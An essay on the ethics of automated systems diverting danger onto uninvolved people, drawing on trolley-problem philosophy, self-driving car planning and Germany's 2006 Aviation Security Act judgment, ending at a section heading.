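# Should AI agents be barred from redirecting harm onto uninvolved third parties?

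## What would the ban forbid?

Automated systems that control machinery can sometimes reduce deaths in an emergency by turning a danger toward someone it would otherwise have missed. Philosophers, lawyers and engineers disagree about whether designers should allow this. Most of the debate concerns self-driving cars and borrows heavily from older philosophical work on runaway trams. One camp wants to minimise casualties, whoever suffers them. The other wants to ban redirecting harm onto uninvolved third parties, meaning people whom the danger would have missed or who had no part in the activity that produced it.

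Suppose a self-driving car's brakes fail. If it holds its course, it will kill two people on the road ahead. If it swerves onto the pavement, it will kill one pedestrian. It has no other path, and its passengers will survive either way. A rule that minimises harm would require the car to swerve, but a ban on redirecting harm would forbid it, so two people would die instead of one.

### The two rules

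A car's software cannot know for certain who will die, so both rules have to use expected deaths. This is the number of deaths in each possible outcome multiplied by that outcome's probability, summed over all outcomes. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) gives the example of a nuclear reactor with a 0.01% chance of a meltdown that would kill 10,000 people, which is one expected death. If a collision at this speed kills a pedestrian four times in five (an invented figure), going straight results in 1.6 expected deaths and swerving results in 0.8.

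Write *A* for the set of actions open to the system and *D*(*a*) for the expected deaths if it takes action *a*. The minimising rule is then:

> choose the *a* in *A* for which *D*(*a*) is lowest, where *D*(*a*) = Σ *p*(*w*) × *d*(*a*, *w*)

Here *w* is one way things might turn out (the pedestrian jumps clear, or does not), *p*(*w*) is its probability, and *d*(*a*, *w*) is the number who die. The minimising rule is a special case of expected utility maximisation, a standard rule in decision theory that *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) sets out for driving. In the general version, the designer scores each outcome for its moral value, and the system picks the action with the highest probability-weighted score. The minimising rule scores each outcome only by the number of deaths.

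The ban adds a step before the arithmetic:

> let *B* be the actions in *A* that bring no uninvolved person into danger; choose the *a* in *B* for which *D*(*a*) is lowest

The ban would still allow harm to be minimised in many cases. If three people stood in the car's path and steering left within the road would spare two of them without endangering anyone new, the car would steer left under either rule. Hübner and White (2018) defend a scheme of this kind in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*. They argue that a car must not "rope uninvolved bystanders into crash situations", even where that would lower the total number of deaths. Their examples of bystanders are a pedestrian on the sidewalk and the customers of a roadside cafe. Among people already involved in the crash, they would let the car minimise harm.

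Two terms in the second formula need defining. Whether an action brings someone into danger depends on the baseline, which is what would happen if the system did not intervene. For the car with failed brakes, the natural baseline is holding its course, and compared with that, the swerve takes the pedestrian from safety to probable death. "Uninvolved" can mean either that the car would have missed the person or that the person was taking no part in motor traffic. The pedestrian is uninvolved in both senses, but a motorist in the next lane is uninvolved only in the first.

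Philosophers call this kind of restriction a side constraint. The term comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, the book opens by declaring that each person has rights that forbid any other person or group to treat them in certain ways. *Nozick on Rights*, a Pomona College course handout, gives the example of a sheriff who can prevent a riot that would kill ten innocent people by executing one innocent person. If the sheriff's only goal were to minimize the number of innocent people killed, he would carry out the execution. A side constraint forbids the execution regardless of how many people die in total.

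In the formulas, the constraint reduces the available options from *A* to *B* without changing how deaths are counted. Giving uninvolved people extra weight would change the count instead. If a designer counted each uninvolved death as five, the car would not swerve and kill one uninvolved person to save two people, but it would do so to save six. Under a side constraint, it would not swerve in either case.

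### Redirecting and creating, doing and allowing

Redirecting a danger means turning an existing one away from some people and toward others. Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, uses two hospital cases to contrast this with creating a new danger. In one, lethal fumes from the building next door are drifting toward a room with five patients, and somebody can deflect them toward a room with one. In the other, a ceiling is about to fall on five patients, and the only mechanism that will hold it up also releases lethal fumes into the room of a sixth. In both cases, if somebody acts, five people live and one dies. But in the first case the fumes already threatened people, while in the second they threaten nobody until the rescuer turns on the mechanism. Thomson thought that deflecting the fumes was permissible and that releasing new ones plainly was not.

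Swerving the car is like deflecting the fumes, because the same moving vehicle then threatens a different person. The ban as stated above would forbid the actions in both hospital cases, because each puts an uninvolved patient in danger. The ban is controversial because it forbids the deflection, which Thomson and many others think a person may do.

The whole debate also relies on a separate distinction between doing harm and merely allowing it. Woollard's *The New Trolley Problem* explains it with the case of Bob, who will die of a snakebite unless he reaches hospital quickly. In one version, a boulder blocks the road, and Bob can clear the road only by pushing the boulder down a slope onto Victor, who is trapped there. In the other, the boulder is already rolling toward Victor, and Bob could stop it by driving his car into its path, but the delay would kill him. In both versions Victor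 dies if Bob saves himself, yet it seems wrong for Bob to push the boulder and acceptable for him to drive on. On Woollard's account, an unbroken chain of events connects Bob's push to Victor's death, whereas in the second version Bob's only connection with the death is that his car was not in the way.

A car that swerves onto the pavement clearly does harm to the pedestrian there. It is much less clear whether the car does harm to the two people in the road if it goes straight on. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, imagined a similar choice, in which the driver of a runaway tram can only steer from one narrow track to another, with five men working on the first and one on the second. Foot held that the driver should steer toward the one. He has a duty not to injure the five and a duty not to injure the one, and since he cannot keep both, he should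 do the least injury he can.

In Thomson's version, the driver has fainted, and the choice falls to a passer-by standing next to a switch that can turn the trolley onto the side track. If the passer-by does nothing, five people die, but he has not killed them, because he was not driving the trolley. His choice is therefore between killing one and letting five die. Thomson thought that he too may turn the trolley, but is not morally required to. Philosophers still dispute whether he may and, if so, why.

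A car with failed brakes can be compared to the driver, who must kill either two people or one, or to the bystander, who must either kill one or let two die. The ban is hard to defend on the first comparison, because it makes the car kill two, but it seems much more natural on the second. Hübner and White think the software's designer is arguably closer to the bystander, though they accept that one could read the situation as Foot read the driver's. Woollard doubts that existing concepts settle the matter. When a human driver skids toward a pedestrian and freezes, we say that the driver hit him, because we treat the car as an extension of the driver's body. Nobody has quite that relation to a driverless car, so people may have to decide by convention whether its movements count as anyone's conduct, and if so, whose.

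Thomson holds that the bystander may turn the trolley but doesn't have to. But a software planner has to output one action, and somebody has to decide in advance which one. A designer who agrees with Thomson therefore still has to choose between the two rules.

### Which systems face the choice, and how often

Self-driving cars get most of the attention, but many other systems could also redirect harm onto third parties. Rail control software could route a runaway train onto a siding where a maintenance crew is working. A controller for dams and floodgates could relieve pressure on a city's levee by flooding a thinly settled valley. An air defence system that intercepts a missile has some influence over which neighbourhood the wreckage falls on. Language-model agents, which act by calling other software, could face the same problem wherever their tools can operate physical controls. An agent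 controlling a power grid, for instance, might prevent a general blackout by cutting power to a district where some residents depend on electrical medical equipment.

Clean dilemmas are rare on the roads. Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, argues that a properly serviced car facing an unavoidable collision should nearly always brake in a straight line. Swerving sharply enough to miss something inside the stopping distance risks losing the tyres' grip, and in a crowded street a car out of control is more dangerous than a controlled stop. The opening case assumes failed brakes, but Davnall argues that brake failures on modern vehicles are rare and usually predictable, and that a self-driving car can monitor its own brakes and require a service long before they fail. That seems right, and it makes the opening case contrived, because with working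 brakes there would usually be no dilemma. Davnall offers the argument as a full solution only for a single vehicle whose possible collisions are with things other than road vehicles.

Other critics go further and think such cases do damage. Heather Roff, in Brookings' *The folly of trolleys*, calls the trolley problem "more like a death knell of any serious conversation" about ethics and autonomous cars, because it distracts people from how the cars work. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) contains the milder complaint that a focus on rare extremes can obscure choices about following distance or yielding to pedestrians, which together make up most of what matters for public safety.

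Keeling replies that a case can be informative even if it never occurs. No real gas consists of particles without size that collide with perfect elasticity, yet the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, describes real gases well under a broad range of conditions. An invented dilemma can similarly isolate one feature of an action. Keeling imagines a motorcyclist skidding toward a crowd on the pavement. A nearby automated car could brake and let the crowd die, or it could accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing him and deflecting the skid. Surely the car is permitted to brake. But if only avoiding harm mattered, it would have to ram him, so a specification that mentions only harm must be missing something. The analogy with gases is imperfect, because physicists can measure how far a real gas departs from the law and nobody has a comparable check on moral judgments. Still, Keeling's reply holds for the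 limited purpose of testing whether a proposed rule leaves anything out.

A better reason to care about the rule is that ordinary driving poses the same choice with smaller risks. Goodall describes a patent in which an automated car in the middle lane of a freeway, with a large truck on its left and a small car on its right, moves toward the small car, presumably because hitting it would do less damage overall. Over millions of miles, drivers of small cars would have slightly more crashes and truck drivers slightly fewer, and none of them would have agreed to it. Another patent, awarded to Google, gives a sample table of penalties for a car deciding whether to pull out from behind a stopped truck. Hitting a pedestrian has a magnitude of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001%, for a penalty of 1. Losing the view from one of the car's cameras has a magnitude of 10 and a probability of 10%, which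 also gives a penalty of 1. Goodall notes that the figures are only illustrative, but any planner of this type needs figures like them, and whoever sets them decides how much danger to one person is acceptable for the sake of something else.

*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of those settings by running a motion planner through 683 simulated traffic scenarios. The planner tried to reduce either the automated car's own risk, the risk to other road users, or the average of the two, with risk defined as the expected severity of a collision. At one T-junction, the car turned left ahead of an approaching vehicle when the planner considered only the car's own risk, but stopped and let the vehicle pass under the other two settings. Compared with considering only the car's own risk, using the average raised that risk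 by between 7.5% and 8.7% and cut the risk to each of the others by between 8.4% and 22.3%. These percentages may not carry over to real streets, because the other vehicles in the simulation did not react to the car and the researchers set by hand how uncertain each was about the car's next move. On real streets too, however, each setting distributes risk differently, and a planner cannot run without one.

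These everyday cases also show that a workable ban needs a threshold of risk below which it does not apply. If any increase in a person's risk counted as endangering them, a car could not edge toward an uninvolved cyclist to give a truck more room, and it could hardly drive at all. Below the threshold, the planner still trades one person's safety against another's. Above it, in the rare emergency, programmers cannot avoid the choice either. As Hübner and White point out, a car in an unavoidable accident will react in some way, whether its programmers thought about the case or let the general driving software determine the result.

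Moral philosophy, constitutional law and criminal law all bear on the choice between the two rules. Moral philosophers have argued for more than half a century about whether to divert a runaway tram from one track to another. Constitutional lawyers, particularly in Germany, have considered whether a state may kill a few innocent people to save many. Criminal lawyers start with the individual who diverts a danger and is tried for the resulting death.

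## Is diverting a danger morally different from creating one?

In the essay that introduced the runaway tram, Foot compared its driver, who can steer away from five men and toward one, with a judge who can stop a mob from killing five hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Foot thought that the driver should plainly steer toward the one man, but that most people would be appalled if the judge framed the innocent man. Both would be exchanging one life for five, so something other than the number of deaths must distinguish the two cases.

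One explanation was the doctrine of double effect, which Catholic writers used in arguments about abortion. It distinguishes what a person intends, either as a goal or as a means to one, from what he merely foresees. Under the doctrine, a person may sometimes knowingly cause, as a side effect, a harm that it would be wrong to aim at. The driver does not aim at the death of the man on the side track. If the man clung to the tunnel wall while the tram went by, the driver would still achieve everything he wanted. The judge's plan, however, requires a man's death. The doctrine excuses a side effect only if the good at stake is serious enough. Foot mentions merchants who sold cooking oil they knew to be poisonous, and who count as murderers although the deaths were not part of their plan.

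Foot rejected the doctrine of double effect because of a hospital case, on which Thomson modelled her case of the falling ceiling. Making a certain gas would save five patients but release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth. The sixth patient's death would be only a side effect, since it helps no one, yet making the gas still seems wrong. Kamm (2013), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, gives an opposite example, in which a driver turns his trolley away from five people only because his enemy is standing on the other track. The driver aims at a death, which reveals something about his character, but Kamm thinks he may still turn the trolley.

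Foot's own proposal was to rank duties instead of intentions. Negative duties (not to injure people) are generally stricter than positive duties (to help them). The tram driver has only negative duties to weigh, so he should injure as few people as he can. The judge and the hospital that makes the gas would each have to injure one person to help five, so they must hold back. So must a surgeon who could save five dying patients by killing a healthy man and sharing out his organs, a case now known as Transplant. But when a doctor's scarce drug could cure either one patient who needs the whole dose or five who each need a fifth of it, only positive duties are at stake, and Foot would give it to the five.

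Foot did not claim that this was the only principle at work. Among other things that might matter, she mentioned in half a sentence whether the person about to suffer is "uninvolved in the threatened disaster". The ban on redirecting harm depends on that idea.

### The bystander and the threat

Thomson's passer-by at the switch challenged Foot's ranking of negative duties above positive ones. Like the surgeon, he has a negative duty not to kill one person and a positive duty to save five, so on Foot's ranking he ought to do nothing. If Thomson was right that he may turn the trolley, killing one person is not always worse than letting five die.

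Foot's ranking also seems to allow too much. In another of Thomson's cases, a fat man is on a footbridge above the track, and pushing him off would stop the trolley. Thomson gave the choice to a bystander, but Kamm gives it to the driver, who can topple the man by pressing a button. Like Foot's driver, he will kill either five people or one, so Foot's ranking apparently implies that he should press it. Kamm thinks he may not, just as the surgeon may not operate.

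Thomson imagined that the surgeon, overworked and careless, had caused the emergency himself by giving the five patients the wrong drug. If they die, he will have killed them, but he still may not cut up the healthy man to save them. Similarly, if a car company's botched repair has put five pedestrians in danger, its fault gives it a strong reason to save them, but no extra right to attack somebody else.

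Thomson's first replacement for Foot's account, published in 1976, relied on the strength of each person's claim. As Hübner and White describe it, the five on the main track might be workmen who knew that the place was dangerous and earned higher wages for working there. The one on the side track might be a picnicker whom the mayor had invited with a guarantee of safety. If the mayor is at the switch, the picnicker has the stronger claim against him, and the mayor should let the five die. By 1985 Thomson described herself as "blundering around in the dark" in that paper, but she kept the case and was surprised that some people thought the mayor could turn the trolley toward the picnicker.

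The case shows that a promise can make a diversion wrong, but it does not explain why diversions are ever right, for a reason Thomson herself gave. Track workers arguably accept the risk of runaway trolleys when they take the job, but nobody asks them to agree to die for five colleagues on another line. And turning the trolley would still seem permissible if the six people were young children, or people someone had pushed out of helicopters. Hübner and White nevertheless use differences in people's claims to argue that pedestrians deserve more protection than motorists.

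In 1985 Thomson looked instead at what the rescuer does to the threat and to the person. On this account, a bystander may save five people by making the thing that threatens them threaten one person instead, provided that his means do not themselves infringe an important right of that person. Turning a trolley meets this condition, because the bystander would have done the man on the side track no wrong if the trolley had somehow missed him. Shoving someone off a footbridge wrongs him even if he lands unhurt. Wobbling the handrail so that he falls is no better, because the rescuer's plan requires making him fall. Minor rights count for less. Some people told Thomson that the bystander could clearly trespass on the one man's land to reach the switch, or use his nail file to work it.

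Foot, in *Killing and Letting Die* (1984), had reached a similar position a year earlier. She asked who had started the "fatal sequence", the chain of events that ends in a death. Suppose rescuers are hurrying by jeep to save five people from the tide. They may drive past a sixth person who is in some other danger and leave him to die. But if he is trapped on the narrow road ahead and safe unless they hit him, they may not drive over him to reach the five. One person dies and five live in both cases, but the rescuers start the fatal sequence only in the second. Foot argued that somebody may switch a runaway tram onto a track with one man on it because this diverts a fatal sequence and does not start a new one. Similarly, in her view, we may not start a flood to put out a fire, even if the fire would kill more people, but we may divert a flood to an area where fewer would drown.

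The two accounts fit the cases, which counts in their favour, but it is unclear why the distinction between diverting a danger and creating one should matter so much. Without the rescuers, the man who drowns in the diverted flood would have been just as safe as the man on the road. Hallborg (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, objects that Foot never explains what makes diverting a special case, and argues that the distinction does not underlie our judgments anyway. Thomson admitted in 1985 that it was not clear to her why only diverting should be exempt, and Hallborg notes that she abandoned the proposal in her 1990 book *The Realm of Rights*.

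### The loop and the lazy Susan

Many people's first thought about Transplant is that the surgeon uses his victim. Thomson tested for this by asking whether the rescue would still work if the victim vanished just before it began. The surgeon could not save anyone without the healthy man, but the bystander could still save his five if the side track were empty. The doctrine of double effect makes much the same distinction.

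Thomson then changed the case so that the side track loops back to the main line. A trolley sent along it would hit the five from the other side, except that the one man on the side track is fat enough to stop it. The bystander now needs the man to be there, because otherwise turning the trolley would save nobody. Thomson thought it was still permissible to turn it, since a few extra yards of track surely cannot make a major moral difference. If she is right, needing someone's body to save others does not always make an act wrong.

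A defender of double effect can consistently reply that the extra track does matter, and Thomson conceded that some people are more uncomfortable with the loop case than with the ordinary one. But the reply is awkward because the bystander throws the same switch and sends the same trolley at the same man in both cases.

Kamm's answer is to look more closely at how the good and the harm come about. Her Principle of Permissible Harm, in its rough version, has two parts:

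An act that causes a lesser harm is permissible if the harm results from the greater good itself, from a component of that good, or from a means that has the good as its "noncausal flip side" (the means constitutes the good rather than causing it). The act is impermissible if a mere means to the good directly causes the harm, or if someone brings about the harm as a mere means to the good.

When a bystander turns the trolley and nothing else threatens the five, their safety is the "flip side" of the trolley's moving away, because its moving away is their being safe rather than a cause of their being safe later. Setting off a bomb on the track, by contrast, causes the trolley to stop, which makes the five safe. If a fragment of the bomb would kill someone nearby, a mere means would kill him, so under the principle neither a bystander nor the driver may set it off.

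The principle differs from the distinction between diverting a danger and creating one, because it can permit creating one. Kamm imagines five people sitting on a giant lazy Susan in the path of a trolley. A bystander can rotate them out of the way, but their weight in the new position will start a rockslide that kills somebody else. The rocks threatened nobody until the bystander acted, so this is a new danger, and Thomson's 1985 account would rule out creating it. Kamm thinks rotating the five is permissible, because the harm comes from their being safe. If she is right, permissibility depends on how the danger arises from the rescue, and whether the danger is old or new is only a rough guide.

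Her principle also applies to the loop case. Turning the trolley frees the five from every danger except the new one that turning it creates, and the man's body then blocks that new danger. The bystander may turn the trolley knowing that the man's body will block it, but may not give it an extra push to make sure that it hits him.

Kamm then gives a counterexample to her own principle. Suppose that a deadly tractor is also heading for the five. If the bystander turns the trolley, it will run over a switch that stops the tractor, but it will also kill one person. Turning the trolley no longer amounts to the five being safe, because the tractor is still coming when the trolley turns. The principle as stated therefore forbids turning the trolley. Yet doing so seems just as acceptable as in the ordinary case, so Kamm concludes that the principle needs amending. She warns her audience that in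 work on the trolley problem, a principle typically fits the known cases until someone invents a new one that forces a change.

### Thomson changes her mind

In *Turning the Trolley* (2008), Thomson gave up the judgment on which all this work depended, that a bystander may turn the trolley. According to Shaver's *Thomson's Trolley Switch* (2011), she despaired of solving the trolley problem and argued that it needed no solution because this judgment was wrong.

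Kamm sets out Thomson's argument. A bystander can send the trolley to the right, where it will kill one workman, send it to the left, where it will kill the bystander himself, or leave it to kill the five. Thomson held that a person who wants to do a good deed, and can make the necessary sacrifice himself, may do it only if he makes that sacrifice. So the bystander may not send the trolley to the right. He need not send it to the left either, because morality does not require anyone to die for five strangers, so he may let the five die. Thomson thought that if there were no left-hand track, a bystander who would not have given his own life still could not decently regard himself as "entitled to make someone else pay" just because he could no longer sacrifice himself.

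Thomson argued separately that even a bystander who would have given his own life may not sacrifice the workman's. The workman has not volunteered to die and has no obligation to.

Kamm objects that imposing a loss on someone is different from demanding that he volunteer for it. A witness may give evidence that convicts a defendant, although she would not have to testify against herself. I may put a shield around five people, knowing that the trolley will bounce off it toward somebody else, even if I would not have done so had it been going to bounce toward me. In her most damaging example, I have a spare life preserver that could save either five people or one. I may throw it to the five, although the one does not want to die and has no duty to drown for them. Thomson's reasoning would seem to forbid that as well. Thomson could limit her principle to killing, but the dispute is about whether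 the bystander may kill, so this would assume the answer. *Thomson's Trolley Problem*, an article on the reversal, also judges the new position illuminating but mistaken.

Kamm thinks there is a better argument for Thomson's conclusion than any Thomson gave. In her example, a trolley is heading for eight people. If the bystander turns it left, it will kill one person. If he turns it right, it will disconnect a life-support machine that he owns and has been using, out of kindness, to keep five other people alive. Kamm believes he should turn it right and let the five die. If so, it is unclear why he may kill one person in the original case, where he could also let five die.

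Kamm tentatively answers that the five on the track have a complaint about being hit by a trolley, whereas people who lose a favour nobody owed them do not. This works well enough when a driver or a company is responsible for the trolley. If a strong wind had set it rolling, there would be nobody to complain about, and she has to say that the five still have a complaint because nobody is treating them rightfully. That stretches the idea of a complaint a long way, and it would have to stretch just as far to cover a natural flood, which an automated system might divert.

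### Are the distinctions illusions?

Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, can take this history as evidence that there was never a moral difference to find. James Rachels argued against the distinction between killing and letting die by imagining a man who drowns a child in a bathtub and another who finds the child drowning and does not pull him out. The two acts seem equally bad, and Rachels asked how the distinction could ever matter if it does not matter here. Foot replied that we have a duty not to drown the child and a duty to rescue him, and that neither man has any excuse. Two duties can be equally serious in one case even if one of them gives way more easily in others, as the duty to rescue does when the jeep is needed elsewhere. That seems a good answer to Rachels, but it doesn't show that diverting a danger is special.

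Peter Unger's objection in *Living High and Letting Die* (1996) is a more serious problem for a ban on redirecting harm. He argued that our reactions depend on how a story sorts people into groups. In his view, we see everyone on the tracks as sharing one problem and the man on the footbridge as outside it, and we are reluctant to bring him in. Unger thought this grouping had no moral weight. He found that people were more willing to accept using a heavy man to stop the trolley when the case also included intermediate options for reducing the deaths. If he is right, whether someone counts as "uninvolved" may depend partly on how the case is described.

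The change in people's reactions isn't enough to establish Unger's conclusion. Kamm, discussing Thomson, points out that an extra option can change what is permissible. It may be right to kill a murderer to stop him, but not if you could shoot him in the leg instead. So the longer list of options might expose a prejudice in our judgment of the shorter one, or it might introduce a new distortion.

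Unger also used a case with three options, which Kamm notes is similar to Thomson's. He held that a bystander may turn a trolley from six people toward three, but that anyone willing to do so should turn it toward one person instead, even if that person is himself. He based this on what he called the Principle of Ethical Integrity, the idea that we must be willing to do to ourselves what we would do to others. Thomson used a very similar idea to reach the opposite conclusion. Unger infers from the permission to sacrifice others that we must be ready to sacrifice ourselves, while Thomson infers from the permission to spare ourselves that we may not sacrifice others, so the shared principle cannot settle which of them is right.

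Differences in probability might also explain the distinctions away. *On the Equivalence of Trolleys and Transplants* (2014) asks whether directly attacking someone differs in itself from harming her as a side effect, once we set aside the often radically different chances of harm and benefit. Foot had already noticed that in real life the man on the side track might find a foothold and live, while the judge has to make sure that his victim dies. She did not think this could rescue double effect. It would not support the ban either if probability is all that lies behind our reactions, because a planner that minimises expected deaths already counts the chance that the man will live.

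Transplant is a problem for the consequentialist view. If only the total matters, and the operation really would save five people for the loss of one, the surgeon should operate. The damage such a practice would do to trust in hospitals does not seem to fully explain why operating is wrong. Foot anticipated a similar explanation in the case of the judge, and pointed out that killing the innocent man is still horrifying if a private person does it and passes him off as the criminal, so that no court is corrupt.

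The minimising rule has critics even in cases where nobody kills. G. E. M. Anscombe, replying to Foot in the same issue of the *Oxford Review*, denied that the doctor has to give the scarce drug to the five. She argued that if he gives it to the one patient who needs all of it, he wrongs nobody, because none of the five can say that he was owed it. Anscombe accepted that greater numbers are a good reason for choosing one group, but denied that a rescuer acts badly if he does not act for that reason.

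### What the ban would need

The verdicts of the main accounts look like this:

| Account | Driver turns the trolley | Bystander turns it | Surgeon takes the organs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double effect | may | may | may not |
| Foot's ranking of duties | should | may not | may not |
| Foot's diverted sequence | should | should | may not |
| Thomson in 1985 | may | may | may not |
| Kamm | may | may | may not |
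| Thomson in 2008 | must | may not | may not |
| Minimising rule | must | must | must |
| Ban on redirecting | may not | may not | may not |

Only the ban forbids the driver to turn the trolley. Like most of the accounts, it rules out what the surgeon does, but these philosophers set out to explain why turning the trolley is different. Most of them treat redirecting harm as an exception to their objections to killing one person to save five, so a supporter of the ban cannot simply borrow those objections.

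Thomson's later view gives the ban less support than it seems to. In her example, a car's brakes fail with five people in the street ahead, and the driver can steer right and kill one person, steer left and kill himself, or take his hands off the wheel. If he takes his hands off, she wrote, he runs the five down and kills them, and he cannot plausibly claim that he merely let them die. If a driverless car counts as a driver, Thomson's later view requires it to swerve in exactly the case where the ban would stop it. Her view supports the ban much better for a system that controls railway points or floodgates and did not set the danger moving, because such a system is in the bystander's position.

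Kant may offer broader support for the ban. His principle that we must never treat a person merely as a means is usually used against the surgeon, but Hallborg notes that one can plausibly read it as prohibiting the killing of the one in every trolley case, including the driver's. A ban based on that reading would require Foot's driver to run down five people when he could have hit one.

A ban could also rest on a reason that applies to machines but not to people. Kamm's work makes such a reason harder to find. She argues that whether a killing is permissible usually depends on how it comes about and on the relation it creates between those who die and those who live. That relation is the same whether the driver or a bystander turns the trolley, and presumably also if software does. Kamm allows exceptions. In the life-support machine case, it matters who acts because the five have no claim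 to that particular person's help. A supporter of the ban would have to find something comparable about machines, perhaps the fact that somebody chooses their rule in advance.

There could still be a good reason to bar AI agents from diverting a danger, because several of the accounts say only that the bystander *may* turn the trolley. People can choose not to do what they are permitted to do, and a law can forbid it for good reasons without implying that it was wrong. So a supporter of the ban can accept what Thomson wrote in 1985 and still argue that machines should never divert a danger, but not on the grounds that diverting it would be wrong in itself.

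### May the one person send it back?

Suppose the man on the side track has his own switch and can send the diverted trolley back to the main line, where it will kill the five. Kamm thinks he may do so, and may even send it toward the bystander who diverted it, although the bystander acted permissibly. An act can be permissible without its victim having a duty to accept the harm. Kamm thinks the man could do the same even if a driver with a duty to turn the trolley had diverted it.

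Thomson's 1985 paper suggests why. She thought the bystander probably wrongs the man on the side track, though permissibly, because the man "did not volunteer his life" and the bystander volunteered it for him. If that is right, the five lives at stake make it permissible to infringe the man's claim but do not cancel it, and it would be strange if he could not defend a claim he still has.

Kamm thinks people may defend themselves in some ways that lead to others' deaths, but not in every way. If a trolley was heading for one person from the start, he may duck, even though it will then kill five people behind him, and he may hold up a shield, even though the trolley will glance off it toward five others. He may not stop it with a bomb that kills five bystanders. She is less sure whether he may push the trolley away from himself and onto five people it never threatened. She thinks a neutral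 bystander may do less for him, and should not give him the shield if that would kill five people, but a friend or bodyguard may take his side.

This matters when there are machines on both sides. Suppose one automated car swerves away from five pedestrians and toward a second car with a single passenger. If the second car dodges, the first will slide into five people at a bus stop. If the second car acts as its passenger's bodyguard, Kamm's view seems to let it dodge. If it is a neutral agent, the answer is less clear, because moving out of the way differs from deflecting the danger, and the passenger has no duty to serve as a barrier. Under the minimising rule, the second car would have to stay and take the impact.

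Read literally, the ban also gives an odd result. As formulated for the car with failed brakes, it rules out any action that brings an uninvolved person into danger. The people at the bus stop are safe as long as the second car stays put, so it would endanger them by moving. The ban would therefore make the car stay and shield them with its passenger's body. A sensible version would have to let a vehicle get out of the way, on Kamm's ground that it is only ending a protection it did not owe.

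Whether the ban permits sending a danger back also depends on which moment is used as the baseline. When the man on the side track reaches for his switch, the bystander has already saved the five. Judged from that moment, the man would be redirecting harm onto people it would otherwise miss, which the ban forbids. Judged from before anyone intervened, he would be restoring the original course of events, which the ban allows. On the earlier baseline, two systems that both obeyed the ban could still come into conflict if a human had diverted the danger first, since one would be protecting the man and the other the five.

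Kamm mentions one case in which the victim ordinarily may not resist: a government may sometimes draft a person who would not have volunteered. The comparison with cars is uncomfortable because a law requiring every vehicle to minimise deaths would stop the second car from dodging. Its passenger would then be closer to the conscript than to the man on the side track.

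## Does human dignity forbid sacrificing a few innocent people to save many?

If a law required every self-driving car to minimise deaths, the state would be deciding in advance that some innocent people will die so that others can live. Some lawyers think human dignity rules out such a law. Their main authority is the *Judgment of 15 February 2006* by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, which struck down a law allowing the air force to shoot down a hijacked passenger plane before terrorists could crash it into people on the ground. A German ethics commission drew on this judgment when it proposed rules for self-driving cars in 2017.

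### The law and the challenge

The German parliament was reacting to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and to a much smaller incident in January 2003. An armed man hijacked a light aircraft, circled above Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank unless he was allowed a phone call to the United States. The authorities evacuated the city centre. After about half an hour they realised that he was a confused man acting alone. He landed after they met his demands, and let the police arrest him.

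Section 14(3) of the Aviation Security Act of 2005 allowed the armed forces to attack a plane if the circumstances suggested that somebody meant to use it to kill people, and if force was the only way to avert the danger. The air force first had to observe the plane and try to warn and reroute it. It could then try to force the plane to land, or fire warning shots. Only the defence minister, or a minister deputising for him, could order pilots to shoot it down.

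Four lawyers, a patent attorney and a flight captain challenged the law, according to the press release *Authorisation to shoot down aircraft in the Aviation Security Act void* (2006). None of them had been hijacked, but they flew often, and the court thought it unreasonable to make them wait to bring a challenge until they were on a plane that the air force was about to shoot down.

They won on two grounds. The first concerned the division of powers. The Basic Law, Germany's constitution, lets the federal armed forces help the states in a disaster, but the court held that they could not use military weapons to do so. That alone was enough to void the section. Lepsius (2006) remarks in *Human Dignity and the Downing of Aircraft* that the court did not have to go on to rule on the passengers' rights. The second ground, the passengers' human dignity, matters more because parliament could remove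 the first by amending the constitution, whereas the Basic Law forbids any amendment that touches human dignity.

### Passengers as "mere objects"

Under the Basic Law, Parliament may limit the right to life by statute if the limit is proportionate, but it may not limit dignity at all. The court reasoned that dignity depends on being alive, so a statute permitting the state to kill is void if the killing also violates the victim's dignity.

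The court decided whether the state violates a person's dignity by using a test that Lepsius traces to the 1950s. The state does so if it turns her into a mere object, by treating her in a way that calls into question her standing as someone with rights of her own. The hijackers have already done this to the passengers, who can no longer control what happens to them. The court thought the state would do it again if it shot the plane down, because the passengers cannot escape or change the decision, and the state would be killing them as a means of saving other people.

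The word "means" doesn't fit this case well. If the passengers vanished, as in Thomson's test, the airliner would be just as dangerous to a skyscraper and the air force could stop it in the same way, so the plan doesn't depend on their deaths. In the language of double effect, those deaths are a foreseen side effect. The minister is much more like the bystander at the switch than the surgeon in Transplant.

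The court also objected that the state would be deciding "unilaterally" whether these people live. This objection fits the trolley case better, because a bystander who turns the trolley also decides whether the man on the side track lives, without giving him a say. If this is the real basis of the judgment, it supports a ban on redirecting harm, but only if turning the trolley, which Thomson and Kamm were trying to defend, is also wrong.

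The court then rejected five arguments for the law. One was that anyone who boards a plane accepts that the state may shoot it down if terrorists seize it. The court called this "an entirely preposterous fiction". Another was that the passengers had become part of the weapon, which the court said treated human beings as part of a thing.

The argument that the passengers are doomed anyway is harder to dismiss. If the plane will hit a skyscraper in four minutes, shooting it down shortens their lives by four minutes and may save thousands of people. The court answered first that the constitution protects every life equally, however little of it remains, and second that nobody on the ground can usually be sure that the passengers are doomed. They might overpower the hijackers, as the passengers may have done on the fourth plane of 11 September, which crashed near Pittsburgh. Only the first answer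 would still hold if the minister did know, and it places a heavy burden on the people in the skyscraper, who would lose decades of life so that the passengers could keep a few minutes.

The fourth argument was that citizens must, if necessary, give up their lives to save the community from destruction. The court did not decide whether such a duty exists, saying that the Aviation Security Act dealt with crimes, some of them by mentally unstable people, and not with attempts to abolish the state. It also limited its conclusion to deployments outside a state of war, so the judgment does not directly address military attacks in which civilians die. Critics of the judgment have pressed most seriously the last argument, that the state has a duty to protect the people on the ground.

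### How much depended on doubt

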